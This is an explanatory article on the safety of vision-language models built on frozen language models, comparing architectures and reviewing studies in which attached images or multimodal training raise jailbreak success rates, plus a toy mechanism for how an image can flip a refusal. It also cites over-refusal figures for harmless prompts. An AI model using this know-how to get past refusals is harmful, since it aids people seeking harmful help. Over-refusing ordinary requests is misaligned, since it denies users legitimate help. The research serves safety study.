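# Safety of vision-language models built on frozen language models

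## How a vision model is attached to an untouched language model

A vision-language model, such as a chatbot that answers questions about photographs, takes images and text as input and writes text as output. Developers usually start with an existing vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a set of vectors, and a language model already trained on a large body of text. They then train a new part, called an adapter, that carries the encoder's output into the language model.

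In many systems, multimodal training also changes the language model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The language model is then called a trained backbone. In other systems, the developers keep all of those weights fixed through every stage of multimodal training, and the language model is called a frozen backbone. The best-known models with a frozen backbone are BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and Llama 3.2 Vision.

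The distinction matters for safety because a chat model learns to decline harmful requests by adjusting its weights during training, and a frozen backbone keeps those weights unchanged. Several of the frozen models still answer harmful requests when an image accompanies the text. Ordinary forgetting cannot be the cause, because it would require the weights to change. Any explanation has to begin with what the adapter passes to the language model, and at what point.

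### The design of 2021 and the reasons for freezing

*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) introduced the frozen design, in a DeepMind system named Frozen. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table that supplies a fixed-length vector, the token's embedding. A stack of transformer layers then processes the sequence of vectors and produces a probability for every possible next token. The frozen design relies on the fact that these layers can also process vectors that didn't come from the table.

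So Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained a vision encoder to produce vectors of the right length. The encoder reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a single vector, a linear map stretches it, and the system cuts the result into two pieces, each the size of a word embedding. (They also tried one piece and four; two worked best.) The pieces go in front of the caption's embeddings as though they were two earlier words. For an image $x$ with caption $y_1, \dots, y_L$, training maximises

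$$\log p_{\theta,\phi}(y \mid x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(y_l \mid i_1, i_2, t_1, \dots, t_{l-1})$$

where $i_1$ and $i_2$ are the image's two vectors, the $t$'s are the embeddings of the caption's tokens, $\theta$ stands for the weights of the language model and $\phi$ for those of the encoder. Only $\phi$ changes. The error signal still passes backward through the whole language model on its way to the encoder, so the encoder learns which vectors make this particular, fixed network write the right caption. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues describe the method as a relative of prefix tuning, in which engineers leave a language model's weights alone and optimise a block of input vectors until the model does a given task. In Frozen, a network computes that block afresh for each image.

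The original argument for leaving the language model unchanged was that captioned images were scarce compared with text. Frozen was trained on about three million image-caption pairs, far less data than the text used to train its 7-billion-parameter language model. Fine-tuning the language model's weights as well made the system generalise worse. On VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, the frozen version answered 29.5% correctly with no worked examples in the prompt, and the fine-tuned version answered 24.0%. With four examples, the gap widened to 38.2% against 29.2%.

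In *Flamingo*, from the same company, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model. Unfreezing the language model lowered the overall score from 70.7 to 62.7. They attributed the drop to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills while it trains on a new objective. The score rose very slightly on one of the five benchmarks, a video-captioning set. Unfreezing also increased the time per training step from 1.74 to 2.42 seconds.

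Later teams froze the language model largely to make training less expensive. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the largest model in *BLIP-2* in under nine days on one machine with 16 GPUs. It had 54 times fewer trainable parameters than the largest Flamingo and beat it by 8.7 points on VQAv2. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's engineers give another reason, which is that adding vision cannot lower performance on text-only tasks when the language weights are fixed. Fixing the weights also let them develop the language and vision parts in parallel.

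Freezing the language model may reduce visual skill, though, and the early comparisons no longer settle whether it does. Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) ranks the Llama vision design below fully fine-tuned models on vision-language benchmarks. In a side experiment in *MiniGPT-4*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) allowed small changes to the language model and added question-answering data. Accuracy on GQA, another visual question benchmark, rose from 32.2% to 43.5%. Because they changed the data and the weights together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from unfreezing.

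### Image tokens: BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4

BLIP-2, from Salesforce, keeps the idea behind Frozen but adds much more processing before the language model. Its vision encoder, in one version the ViT-L/14 network from OpenAI's CLIP, divides a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into a 16-by-16 grid of squares, each 14 pixels wide. It returns one vector for each of the 256 squares and one for the whole picture, for a total of 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

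The next component, the Q-Former, is a small transformer with 188 million parameters, including 32 learned vectors called queries. Transformers move information by attention, in which each position in a sequence takes a weighted average of vectors at other positions, with weights that depend on their content. The queries exchange information through self-attention, which uses vectors from the same sequence. Every second block also has cross-attention, which uses vectors from a different sequence, in this case the 257 image vectors. The Q-Former outputs 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, whatever the resolution of the image. This is less than a tenth as many numbers as the image vectors contain.

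A linear layer $W$ then converts each of these vectors $z_k$ to the length of a word embedding in the chosen language model. The results are the image tokens. They go in front of the embedded prompt, so the language model receives the sequence

$$[\,W z_1, \dots, W z_{32},\; t_1, \dots, t_L\,]$$

and processes it like any other. From the first layer on, every word of the prompt can attend to the image tokens. No rule ties an image token to an entry in the vocabulary. Training shapes these vectors only by way of the text that follows them.

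Li and colleagues trained the Q-Former in two stages. In the first, without a language model, the Q-Former learned three tasks at once from 129 million captioned images: bringing an image's vectors close to those of its own caption and away from those of others, generating the caption, and telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. In the second, they attached the frozen language model and trained the Q-Former and the linear layer until the language model wrote suitable captions. They used two families of language model, OPT, which had been trained only on raw text, and FlanT5, which had also been trained to follow instructions. FlanT5 has a separate encoder and decoder, and the image tokens enter the encoder together with the first part of the text.

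Leaving out the first stage made the results much worse. With OPT, performance dropped drastically as training went on, which Li and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting. The term is odd because OPT's weights never changed, so the deterioration was in the vectors the Q-Former supplied. Evidently, a frozen language model can lose a skill in practice even though its weights still hold it.

When the team later fine-tuned BLIP-2 for captioning and question answering, they updated the vision encoder along with the Q-Former and again kept the language model frozen. In this literature, "frozen" therefore describes a particular part at a particular stage, and the vision encoder and language model often differ in whether they are frozen.

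In *InstructBLIP*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BLIP-2 models to follow instructions, using 13 datasets of captioning, question answering and similar tasks. They updated only the Q-Former's weights in this stage. They also built versions on Vicuna, a chat model derived from Meta's LLaMA, which first required repeating BLIP-2's pre-training.

InstructBLIP's main novelty is that the user's text goes into the Q-Former as well as the language model. In the Q-Former, the text interacts with the 32 queries, so the same photograph yields different image tokens for different requests. In the version built on FlanT5-XL, removing this link lowered the average score on the datasets used in training from 94.1 to 89.8. The link also matters for safety because it gives a harmful request a second path to the language model. That path runs through the Q-Former, whose instruction training covered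 seven task categories, none of them about refusing.

For MiniGPT-4, Zhu and colleagues trained only a single linear layer, which connects BLIP-2's vision encoder and Q-Former to Vicuna. They kept all three of those components frozen. The first training stage ran for 20,000 steps on about five million image-text pairs and took ten hours on four GPUs. After that stage, 35% of the model's detailed descriptions and 32% of its poems failed in a test on 100 images, with repeated words, sentence fragments or irrelevant passages.

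A second stage trained the model on roughly 3,500 cleaned-up image descriptions in Vicuna's own conversation format. It lasted 400 steps, about seven minutes on one GPU. Failures fell from a third of cases to 2% for descriptions and 1% for poems. Zhu and colleagues present this as a matter of usability, but it is also direct evidence that a frozen language model's prose can be corrected from outside, since the only weights that changed were in one linear layer that isn't part of Vicuna.

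The Q-Former is dispensable in this setting. A variant that fed the vision encoder's output straight to the linear layer scored 56.9% instead of 58.2% on one benchmark and 33.4% instead of 32.2% on another. Producing image tokens requires only an encoder and some map into the embedding space, and any further components depend on how much compression is wanted.

### Gated cross-attention: Flamingo and Llama 3.2 Vision

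Flamingo feeds visual information into the language model through new layers placed between the model's own layers. The image's vectors take up no positions in the text sequence, which gains only markers showing where an image belongs.

The photograph first passes through a frozen convolutional encoder, which returns a grid of features. A module called the Perceiver Resampler, which does much the same job as the Q-Former, boils these down to 64 vectors. Call them $X$. The text meanwhile enters the language model in the ordinary way. Let $H$ hold the hidden vectors, one row for each text token, at the point where they are about to enter a given frozen layer. Leaving aside normalisation and the division of attention into several heads, the inserted block computes

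$$H' = H + \tanh(\alpha)\;\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(HW_Q)(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)XW_V$$

$$H'' = H' + \tanh(\beta)\;\mathrm{FFN}(H')$$

and the frozen layer then receives $H''$ in place of $H$. In the first line each text token compares itself with the 64 image vectors and adds a weighted mixture of them to its own vector ($d$ is the length of the vectors compared). The second line is an ordinary feed-forward layer, a small network that acts on each token separately. The three $W$ matrices, the feed-forward layer and the gates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are all new, and training adjusts them.

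Both gates start at zero. Because $\tanh(0) = 0$, $H'' = H$ and the system initially reproduces the original language model exactly. Training then opens the gates as far as this helps to predict text. When Alayrac and colleagues removed the gates, the overall score fell by 4.2 points and training became unstable. In a trained Flamingo, the hidden vectors that reach the frozen layers already carry a visual contribution, and each inserted block adds another. In BLIP-2, by contrast, an image influences the language model only through 32 extra positions at the input.

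Flamingo comes in three sizes, built on Chinchilla language models of 1.4, 7 and 70 billion parameters. The smallest has a new block before every language layer, the middle one before every fourth and the largest before every seventh. Even so, the largest has 10.2 billion trainable parameters. If a conversation contains several images, each text token attends directly only to the most recent image before it. The team trained the new parts in a single stage on captioned images, captioned videos and web pages with their images in place. They also added a token to the vocabulary to mark the end of a chunk of text, and learned its embedding.

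Meta followed the same plan for Llama 3.2 Vision, which it released in September 2024 in versions of 11 and 90 billion parameters. The vision chapter of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the design most fully. That paper came out two months earlier, when Meta still considered its vision models unready for release, so the released models may differ in some details.

Llama 3's image encoder is a vision transformer that cuts each tile of an image into patches, and a large image can fill up to four tiles. Meta found that encoders trained to match images with captions lose fine detail about location, so the adapter takes features from five intermediate layers as well as the last, giving 7,680 numbers per patch. In training, an image averaged 2,308 vectors and its text only 192 tokens. This imbalance is one of Meta's reasons for using cross-attention, which spares the image vectors from passing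 through the language model's own feed-forward layers. A cross-attention layer follows every fourth layer of the language model. In the largest Llama 3 model, these layers add about 100 billion parameters to the original 405 billion. The paper's description of the adapter mentions no gate, but Meta's published code for Llama 3.2 Vision applies a tanh gate to each cross-attention layer, starting at zero as in Flamingo.

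Training began with the base language model, which predicts text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. Meta trained the cross-attention layers and the vision encoder on about six billion image-text pairs, then on some 500 million selected for quality. Before the next stage, Meta replaced the base model's weights with those of the instruction-tuned version, which had been through chat and safety training. It kept these weights fixed too during all later fine-tuning, which included supervised training on conversations about images and direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

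The term "untouched" needs a small qualification for Llama. Multimodal training changed none of the language weights, but most of the adapter's training used a different language model from the one it was deployed with.

### Which models kept their language weights fixed

The table sets out what each model's builders trained. The last three rows are models that people often mistake for frozen ones.

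| Model | Language model | Parts trained, by stage | Language weights fixed throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 7B model trained on web text | Vision encoder and its linear map | Yes |
| Flamingo | Chinchilla 1.4B, 7B or 70B | Main training: resampler, gated cross-attention, one new token. Benchmark fine-tuning: vision encoder as well | Yes |
| BLIP-2 | OPT 2.7B or 6.7B; FlanT5-XL or XXL | Stage 1: Q-Former. Stage 2: Q-Former and linear layer. Task fine-tuning: Q-Former and vision encoder | Yes |
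| InstructBLIP | FlanT5-XL or XXL; Vicuna 7B or 13B | BLIP-2's two stages, then the Q-Former | Yes |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna | Stages 1 and 2: one linear layer | Yes, except in a side experiment |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | Llama 3.1 8B or 70B | Pre-training and fine-tuning: cross-attention layers and vision encoder | Yes, with base weights exchanged for instruction-tuned ones |
| LLaVA | Vicuna | Stage 1: projection layer. Stage 2: projection layer and language model | No |
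| MiniGPT-v2 | Llama-2-Chat 7B | All three stages: projection layer and low-rank changes to the language model | No |
| Phi-4-multimodal | Phi-4-Mini 3.8B | Stage 1: projector. Stage 2: projector and vision encoder. Stage 3: both, plus low-rank changes. Stage 4: projector and low-rank changes | Base weights yes, but low-rank changes act on image inputs |

Flamingo's entry is partly inferred. The vision encoder is the only part that Alayrac and colleagues mention unfreezing for benchmark fine-tuning. Li and colleagues count 10.6 billion trainable parameters for the largest model during fine-tuning, too few to include its 70-billion-parameter language model.

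LLaVA causes the most confusion because, like MiniGPT-4, it connects an image encoder to Vicuna through a linear layer. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) froze the language model only in the first stage, when they trained the linear layer on 595,000 captioned images. In the second stage they updated Vicuna itself, making three passes over 158,000 instruction examples. Much of the research on why images weaken safety used LLaVA or its successors, so further argument is needed to apply its findings to frozen language models.

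MiniGPT-v2 shares a name and several developers with MiniGPT-4 but belongs on the other side of the line. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MiniGPT-v2*, tuned Llama-2-Chat with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA leaves a large weight matrix $W$ in place and learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA.$$

The rank, here 64, is the width of the thin matrices and limits how complex the change can be. The developers applied the change to two of the matrices in each attention layer. In the last stage they mixed in text-only instructions because, they explain, long vision-language training can reduce the language model's conversational ability. This would have been unnecessary if the language model had stayed frozen. A safety result for "MiniGPT" is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two models the researchers tested.

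Phi-4-multimodal is a borderline case. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* describes its base language model as entirely frozen, which is accurate for text-only prompts. When the input includes an image, however, the system adds low-rank updates to every linear layer of the language model, so each layer computes with $W + BA$ instead of $W$. These updates total 370 million parameters and were learned in multimodal training. The fine-tuning data also included safety examples. For explaining failures on images, Phi-4-multimodal belongs with the models whose language backbones were trained.

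Vision-language models now rarely keep the language model fully frozen. According to Microsoft's report, which covers the main recent open families, including LLaVA, Qwen-VL, InternVL and Molmo, such models generally fine-tune it. Llama 3.2 Vision is the most recent model in the table that keeps its language weights entirely fixed, and it is still available to download and run. Meta dropped this design for Llama 4 (2025), which it trained on text and images together. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents BLIP-2, which connects frozen networks with a trainable bridge, as a clear template. The developers of the leading closed models disclose too little about training for outsiders to tell with confidence whether they freeze the language model.

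### Refusals, jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A model refuses when it declines to carry out a harmful request, such as one for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. If a frozen language model would have answered the same text without an image, its answer with the image is default behaviour rather than a jailbreak. Li and colleagues warned in 2023 that BLIP-2 inherits the risks of its language model because that model is frozen, and Alayrac and colleagues made much the same point about Flamingo. The language models in the table differ widely in how much refusal training they had.

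Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which some papers call the unsafe rate. It is the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered harmfully. For $N$ requests $q_k$ with responses $r_k$,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} J(q_k, r_k)$$

where $J$ is 1 if the judge finds the response harmful and 0 if not.

The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded is normally a program, since test sets can contain thousands of requests. The crudest kind searches each response for stock phrases of apology and counts any response without one as a successful attack. Other judges are classifiers trained on labelled examples, or strong language models given written criteria for what counts as harmful help. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate, especially for older vision-language models. A model may ignore the request and describe the picture,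 or produce gibberish, as MiniGPT-4 often did before its second stage of training. A phrase-matching judge would wrongly count both responses as successful attacks because neither is a refusal.

Rates from different papers are for this reason hard to compare, even when they concern the same model. The more informative figure is a difference within one study, with the requests and the judge held constant:

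$$\Delta = \mathrm{ASR}(\text{text with image}) - \mathrm{ASR}(\text{text alone})$$

For a frozen backbone the second term describes the original language model, and $\Delta$ measures what the image and the adapter add.

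## The view that multimodal training makes the model forget its refusals

A common explanation for the weak safety of vision-language models is safety forgetting, a loss of refusals caused by changes to the language model's weights. A chat model's refusals depend on weight adjustments made late in its training. Multimodal training changes the same weights again, this time on captions and questions about photographs, which almost never reward a refusal, so the earlier adjustments are gradually lost. If this explanation is right, the image hardly matters, and the model should also comply with harmful text-only requests more often than it did before multimodal training.

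Refusals are easy to damage by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass on Alpaca, a standard set of text instructions with no harmful purpose. They then gave the model harmful requests and had GPT-4 score its answers on a five-point scale. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. With Dolly, another ordinary instruction set, it rose from 0.6% to 12.1%. They also connected the model to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, the visual instruction data behind LLaVA, and the share rose from 0% to 18.8%. Since text data did nearly as much damage as visual data, the loss seems to come from further training in general.

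### Losses in models with trained backbones

Testing the forgetting view takes two measurements that researchers often merge. Write $V$ for a vision-language model and $L$ for the language model its developers started from. The total rise in attack success rate splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_V(\text{text with image}) - \mathrm{ASR}_L(\text{text}) = \big[\mathrm{ASR}_V(\text{text}) - \mathrm{ASR}_L(\text{text})\big] + \big[\mathrm{ASR}_V(\text{text with image}) - \mathrm{ASR}_V(\text{text})\big]$$

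The first bracket compares the two models on the same text with no image, so any forgetting must appear there. The second bracket is $\Delta$, the effect of adding an image to the trained model's input.

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) give the fullest measurement of how multimodal training affects a model's refusals. They started from Llama-2-Chat 7B, which had already had extensive safety training, and followed LLaVA's two-stage recipe. Before training, they removed every example whose text or image automatic classifiers flagged as unsafe, so the model is unlikely to have simply copied harmful answers from its data.

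On text-only requests, the attack success rate rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Average accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages stayed at 51.4%. Training made the model refuse less often but barely changed its other abilities, so general deterioration can't explain the result.

The average depends mostly on WildJailbreak, a collection of requests that often hide their purpose in elaborate wording. The rate there rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. On SorryBench, a broader set of unsafe requests, it rose fourfold, from 6.5% to 26.2%.

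Lee, Kim and colleagues also measured how often each model refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Llama-2-Chat refused 68.0% of them and the vision model 19.6%, so part of what the model lost was excessive caution. A general drop in refusals probably doesn't fully explain the change, though, because in the same experiment on Vicuna, compliance with harmful text requests rose from 11.6% to 58.7% while refusals of harmless questions barely moved, from 27.3% to 25.3%.

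To locate the damage, Lee, Kim and colleagues compared the vectors inside Llama-2-Chat before and after vision training as it processed harmful questions. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Similarity was close to 1 in the first layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and about 0.2 in the deepest ones. Earlier research had identified layers 6 to 14 as the most important for recognising malicious requests. The team therefore repeated the training with those layers' weights fixed, and then with other groups of layers fixed instead.

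| Language layers kept fixed | Attack success, text only | Attack success, with images | Accuracy on visual benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 65.1% |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 65.2% |
| 15 to 31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 48.3% |

Keeping layers 6 to 14 fixed during training preserved some refusals on text. Keeping layers 15 to 31 fixed preserved none, although they make up more than half of the network and had drifted furthest. Which weights change evidently matters more than how many. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the fully trained model scores 58.6% here and 54.4% in the main comparison, which makes the improvement either 17 or 13 points. In Vicuna, the improvement was 11 points.

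The results with images are more relevant to frozen backbones. There, keeping the same layers fixed lowered the rate only from 97.3% to 91.5%. Lee, Kim and colleagues suggest that the safety knowledge they preserved was mostly about text. Protecting the weights may therefore do little for behaviour on images, though the experiment can't establish this for a fully frozen model, since the other 23 layers still changed. The gap between the text and image columns can't serve as $\Delta$ either, because the image tests used different requests and some of them put the harmful content in the picture.

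Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, argued that multimodal training makes models of several designs forget their refusals. They compared three vision-language models with trained backbones, LLaVA-1.5 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer2, with the language models they were built on. They asked 40 questions from eight prohibited areas, such as fraud and privacy violations, first plainly and then with four jailbreak prompts that had worked on ChatGPT. They labelled all 1,800 responses by hand, which avoids the crude errors of phrase-matching judges.

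All three vision models gave harmful answers more often than the language models they were built on. LLaVA's rate was 27.5 percentage points higher than Vicuna's with jailbreak prompts and 6 points higher without. The 6-point gap is weak evidence, since it amounts to only two or three answers out of 40.

Pantazopoulos and colleagues always gave the vision models an image, either a photograph chosen to match the question or a plain white picture meant to imitate text-only input. A white picture still goes through the encoder and adds image tokens to the input, so the study measured the combined effect of the training and the image. The team lists removing the image completely among the things they did not try. Their results show that the choice of image affects safety. With a jailbreak prompt, the white picture produced more harmful answers than the matching photograph, and without one it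 produced fewer. The weights were the same in both conditions, so forgetting can't account for that difference.

They present forgetting as the more plausible of two explanations but don't test it. The other explanation is that the model has competing objectives, to follow the instruction and to respect its safety training. The circumstantial evidence for forgetting is reasonable, since as far as they could determine, LLaVA's training data contained no refusals of malicious prompts.

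*PolyJailbreak* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attempts a cleaner comparison. It puts 400 harmful requests, without images, to LLaVA-1.5 7B and to its backbone, Vicuna 7B. LLaVA complied with 45.0% and Vicuna with 36.5%, a difference of 34 requests. The gap persisted when an invented conversation preceded the request. After a harmless conversation the rates were 21.25% for LLaVA and 18.5% for Vicuna, and after a malicious one they were 38.75% and 31.5%. In an example about exploiting software vulnerabilities, LLaVA's attention to the word "exploit" and similar warning signs was also weaker than Vicuna's. This could plausibly cause refusals to fail, but it is only one example.

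Two details weaken the headline figure. Elsewhere in the same paper, LLaVA's text-only rate is 37.0%, which would put it only two requests above Vicuna. The two models also received slightly different inputs, because LLaVA's prompt kept a placeholder token for the missing image, and the model gave that token considerable attention in many layers.

The measurements without an image compare as follows.

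| Study | Backbone | Requests | Before vision training | After vision training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-Chat 7B | The team's own set | 0% | 18.8% |
| Lee, Kim and colleagues | Llama-2-Chat 7B | SorryBench | 6.5% | 26.2% |
| Lee, Kim and colleagues | Llama-2-Chat 7B | WildJailbreak | 10.9% | 58.1% |
| Lee, Kim and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | Both sets | 11.6% | 58.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | 400 direct requests | 36.5% | 45.0% (elsewhere 37.0%) |

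The last two rows concern the same backbone and the same training recipe, yet one gap is 47 points and the other at most 8.5. Differences between the judges may explain some of this. The wording of the requests probably explains more, because all the large losses are on disguised requests, both in WildJailbreak and in the jailbreak prompts of Pantazopoulos and colleagues. Vision training seems to weaken a model's ability to recognize disguised harmful requests more than its tendency to refuse blunt ones. Either way, trained backbones do forget refusals, and the loss can be large.

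### Why the argument stops at a frozen backbone

None of these experiments involved a frozen backbone, and for such a model the first bracket is zero by construction. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the language model, $\phi$ those of the adapter and $t$ a text prompt. If there is no image, the adapter has nothing to work on, and

$$p_{\theta,\phi}(y \mid \text{no image}, t) = p_\theta(y \mid t)$$

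for every possible response $y$. The same weights receive the same input, so they produce the same probabilities. If the original model refused a request 99 times in 100, the vision model does so too, whatever images its developers trained it on and for however long. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues wrote of their frozen system that it retains all of the language model's capabilities. For text this is a matter of arithmetic, and it covers refusals as much as grammar.

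In BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, the identity is easy to see because removing the 32 image tokens leaves the ordinary embedded prompt. Llama 3.2 Vision instead inserts cross-attention layers into the language model. Wang and colleagues argue that the image's contribution to attention is zero when there is no image, so each inserted layer passes the text through unchanged. But each layer also contains a feed-forward network that acts on the text's own vectors, and once training has opened its gate, it would alter them even without an image. The identity therefore holds only if the software bypasses the whole inserted layer, as the published code for Llama 3.2 Vision does when the input contains only text.

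Wang and colleagues conclude that vision-language models built on frozen language models largely keep those models' refusals. With that correction, their architectural argument is enough to support this conclusion for text-only input. They tested Llama 3.2 Vision both with and without images, but they don't report how its text-only answers compare with those of the Llama 3.1 model it is built on.

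A careless comparison can still turn up a gap, for reasons unrelated to forgetting:

- The chat template may differ. This is the fixed text that marks where the user's turn begins and ends, and safety training took place with one particular version of it.
- The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, may differ. Qi and colleagues found harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo at rates between 0% and 5.5% before any fine-tuning, and they attribute such differences to the system prompts.
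- The vision model's software may leave a placeholder token in the prompt, as it did in LLaVA's case, or may insist on an image, so that the researcher supplies a blank one.
- The two setups may load different versions of the language model, or store its weights at different numerical precision.
- Most systems choose each word at random according to its probability. Two runs of the same model then give different answers, and on a few dozen requests the rates can easily differ by several points.

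Some of these are easy to avoid. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe a suitable control in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, although they used it to measure visual skill. They kept the text and generation settings the same, sent no image, and deleted the image placeholders from the prompt. If a frozen model still complied more often than its backbone under those conditions, by more than chance would explain, that would point to a mistake in the setup.

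### What an image can change without changing any weight

The model behaves identically to the original language model only when there is no image. When there is one, a cross-attention layer adds a new term to each word's internal vector before the next frozen layer receives it, so that layer applies its unchanged weights to a different input.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how little this takes. Suppose the frozen network refuses whenever the refusal margin, $m = r \cdot h$, is positive. The margin measures how far a word's vector $h$ extends along a fixed direction $r$. For one harmful request in plain text, the margin is 1.2, so the model refuses.

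Now the user attaches an image. Cross-attention computes a mixture $a$ of the image's vectors, and the gate scales it:

$$m' = r \cdot \big(h + \tanh(\alpha)\,a\big) = m + \tanh(\alpha)\,(r \cdot a)$$

Let training have moved the gate's parameter $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5, so that $\tanh(\alpha) \approx 0.462$, and let the image term $r \cdot a$ be $-3$. Then

$$m' = 1.2 + 0.462 \times (-3) \approx -0.19$$

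and the model complies. No language weight has changed, and neither has the rule for refusing. Take the image away and the margin is 1.2 again.

With this image, any gate above 0.4 switches the model from refusing to complying. Alayrac and colleagues start Flamingo's gates at zero, where no image can have any effect. If the image term were positive, at $+3$, the margin would rise to about 2.59 and the model would refuse more firmly than before. An image can therefore weaken or strengthen a refusal even when the language model is frozen. A real model has many layers, later ones can cancel or amplify what earlier ones add, and refusal may not depend on a single direction.

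Image tokens open the same possibility by another route. In one attention head of the first layer, leaving aside any shift in word positions, the output for a word is

$$o = (1-\lambda)\,o_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,o_{\text{image}}$$

where $o_{\text{text}}$ is what the head would have produced without an image and $\lambda$ is the share of the word's attention that goes to image tokens. So the image adds something, and it also dilutes what the word gathers from the rest of the request. Later layers then work on vectors that have already changed.

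"Forgetting" can mean either that the language model's weights have changed and its refusals are damaged even in plain text, or that the weights are intact and the refusals fail only while an image is present. The literature doesn't always distinguish the two. BLIP-2, for example, describes catastrophic forgetting in OPT, whose weights were frozen. Only the first condition is safety forgetting as defined here. Removing the image usually reveals which condition a model has.

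Phi-4-multimodal is an exception to the test because its low-rank changes to the language model apply only to inputs with images. Removing the image would restore its original refusals, but forgetting could still explain its failures on images. Intact refusals on text therefore don't prove that the backbone is frozen, although a frozen backbone guarantees them.

### Whether the adapter learned to comply

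A defender of the forgetting view can reasonably reply that multimodal training still changed the adapter's weights, using data that contains almost no refusals. The adapter may have learned to favour compliance. The cause would then be much the same as in LLaVA, but the damage would be in the adapter.

The mechanism is plausible. As Li and colleagues note, both Frozen and Flamingo train their new parts with a language-modelling loss, which rewards whatever makes the correct caption or answer more probable. The adapter can do that by conveying what is in the photograph, but also by conveying that an answer should begin at once. A text-only chat model tends somewhat to answer questions about photographs by apologising that it can't see images. Every training example penalises that opening, and only the adapter can suppress it. Refusals of harmful requests often begin with the same words, so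 the adapter could suppress those too.

A simple adapter could change the frozen model's behavior. Any component that its image tokens share across all photographs works like fixed text placed before every prompt. MiniGPT-4's second training stage is a mild example, since training one linear layer for a few minutes changed how a frozen Vicuna wrote.

The most direct evidence that adapters pick up such habits comes from Lee, O'Neill and colleagues. They trained a projector of about 50 million parameters to connect an image encoder to frozen language models of up to 743 billion parameters. Several of these were Qwen3 models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer, but every reply in the 131,072 training conversations had an empty reasoning section. After this stage, the team switched reasoning mode on and tested the models on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions with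 images. The 4-billion-parameter model reasoned in only 19% of its responses and the 8-billion-parameter model in 26%. On BLINK, a test of simpler visual skills, the figures were 0% and 8%.

An adapter had therefore passed a habit from its training data to language models with fixed weights, and the habit overrode an explicit setting. A second stage of training, which also changed only the projector, restored the reasoning. It rewarded correct solutions with visible reasoning to mathematics problems shown as images.

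The parallel with refusals is close but incomplete, because Lee, O'Neill and colleagues did not measure refusals. An adapter might make a model skip its reasoning section much more easily than it could change the model's refusals, since skipping is a matter of format and refusing depends on what the user asks for. The effect was also weaker in bigger models. On MMMU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter model still reasoned in 81% of its responses and the 32-billion-parameter model in 62%. A compliance habit might weaken with size in the same way, which would matter for the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision.

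Experiments on text-only models measure safety more directly. Prompt tuning, a close relative of prefix tuning, trains only a short block of input vectors. P-tuning is similar, but a small network produces the vectors, much as an adapter produces image tokens. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared these methods with LoRA and with IA³, which rescales signals inside the network. P-tuning made safety worse in all 11 categories of harm and prompt tuning in seven, while LoRA and IA³ each improved it in six. This is the reverse of the order we would expect if damage to safety depended on how far training reaches into the language model. The results varied considerably between models, with the largest drops in Mistral, and safety did not change in a consistent direction across all the methods. Qi and colleagues also report, in an appendix, that safety declined under prefix tuning and LLaMA-Adapter,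 two methods that keep the original weights fixed.

These results establish that new parts around a fixed language model can weaken its refusals, but they don't show whether the adapters of BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 or Llama 3.2 Vision did so. Captions of ordinary photographs contain few requests that a chat model would refuse as harmful, so training on them has little direct effect on how the adapter behaves near such requests. For refusals to weaken, a habit of answering learned from harmless cases would have to carry over to harmful ones.

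The contents of the training data matter when the backbone is trainable. Lee, Kim and colleagues added VLGuard, a set of safety examples with images, to the training data of their Llama-2 vision model. The attack success rate fell from 96.2% to 3.1% on image tests, but only from 54.4% to 44.8% on text alone. The model had learned to refuse when an image was present but recovered few of its refusals in plain text. If the backbone had been frozen, the text-only rate would not have changed, and the adapter would have had to learn all of the image refusals itself.

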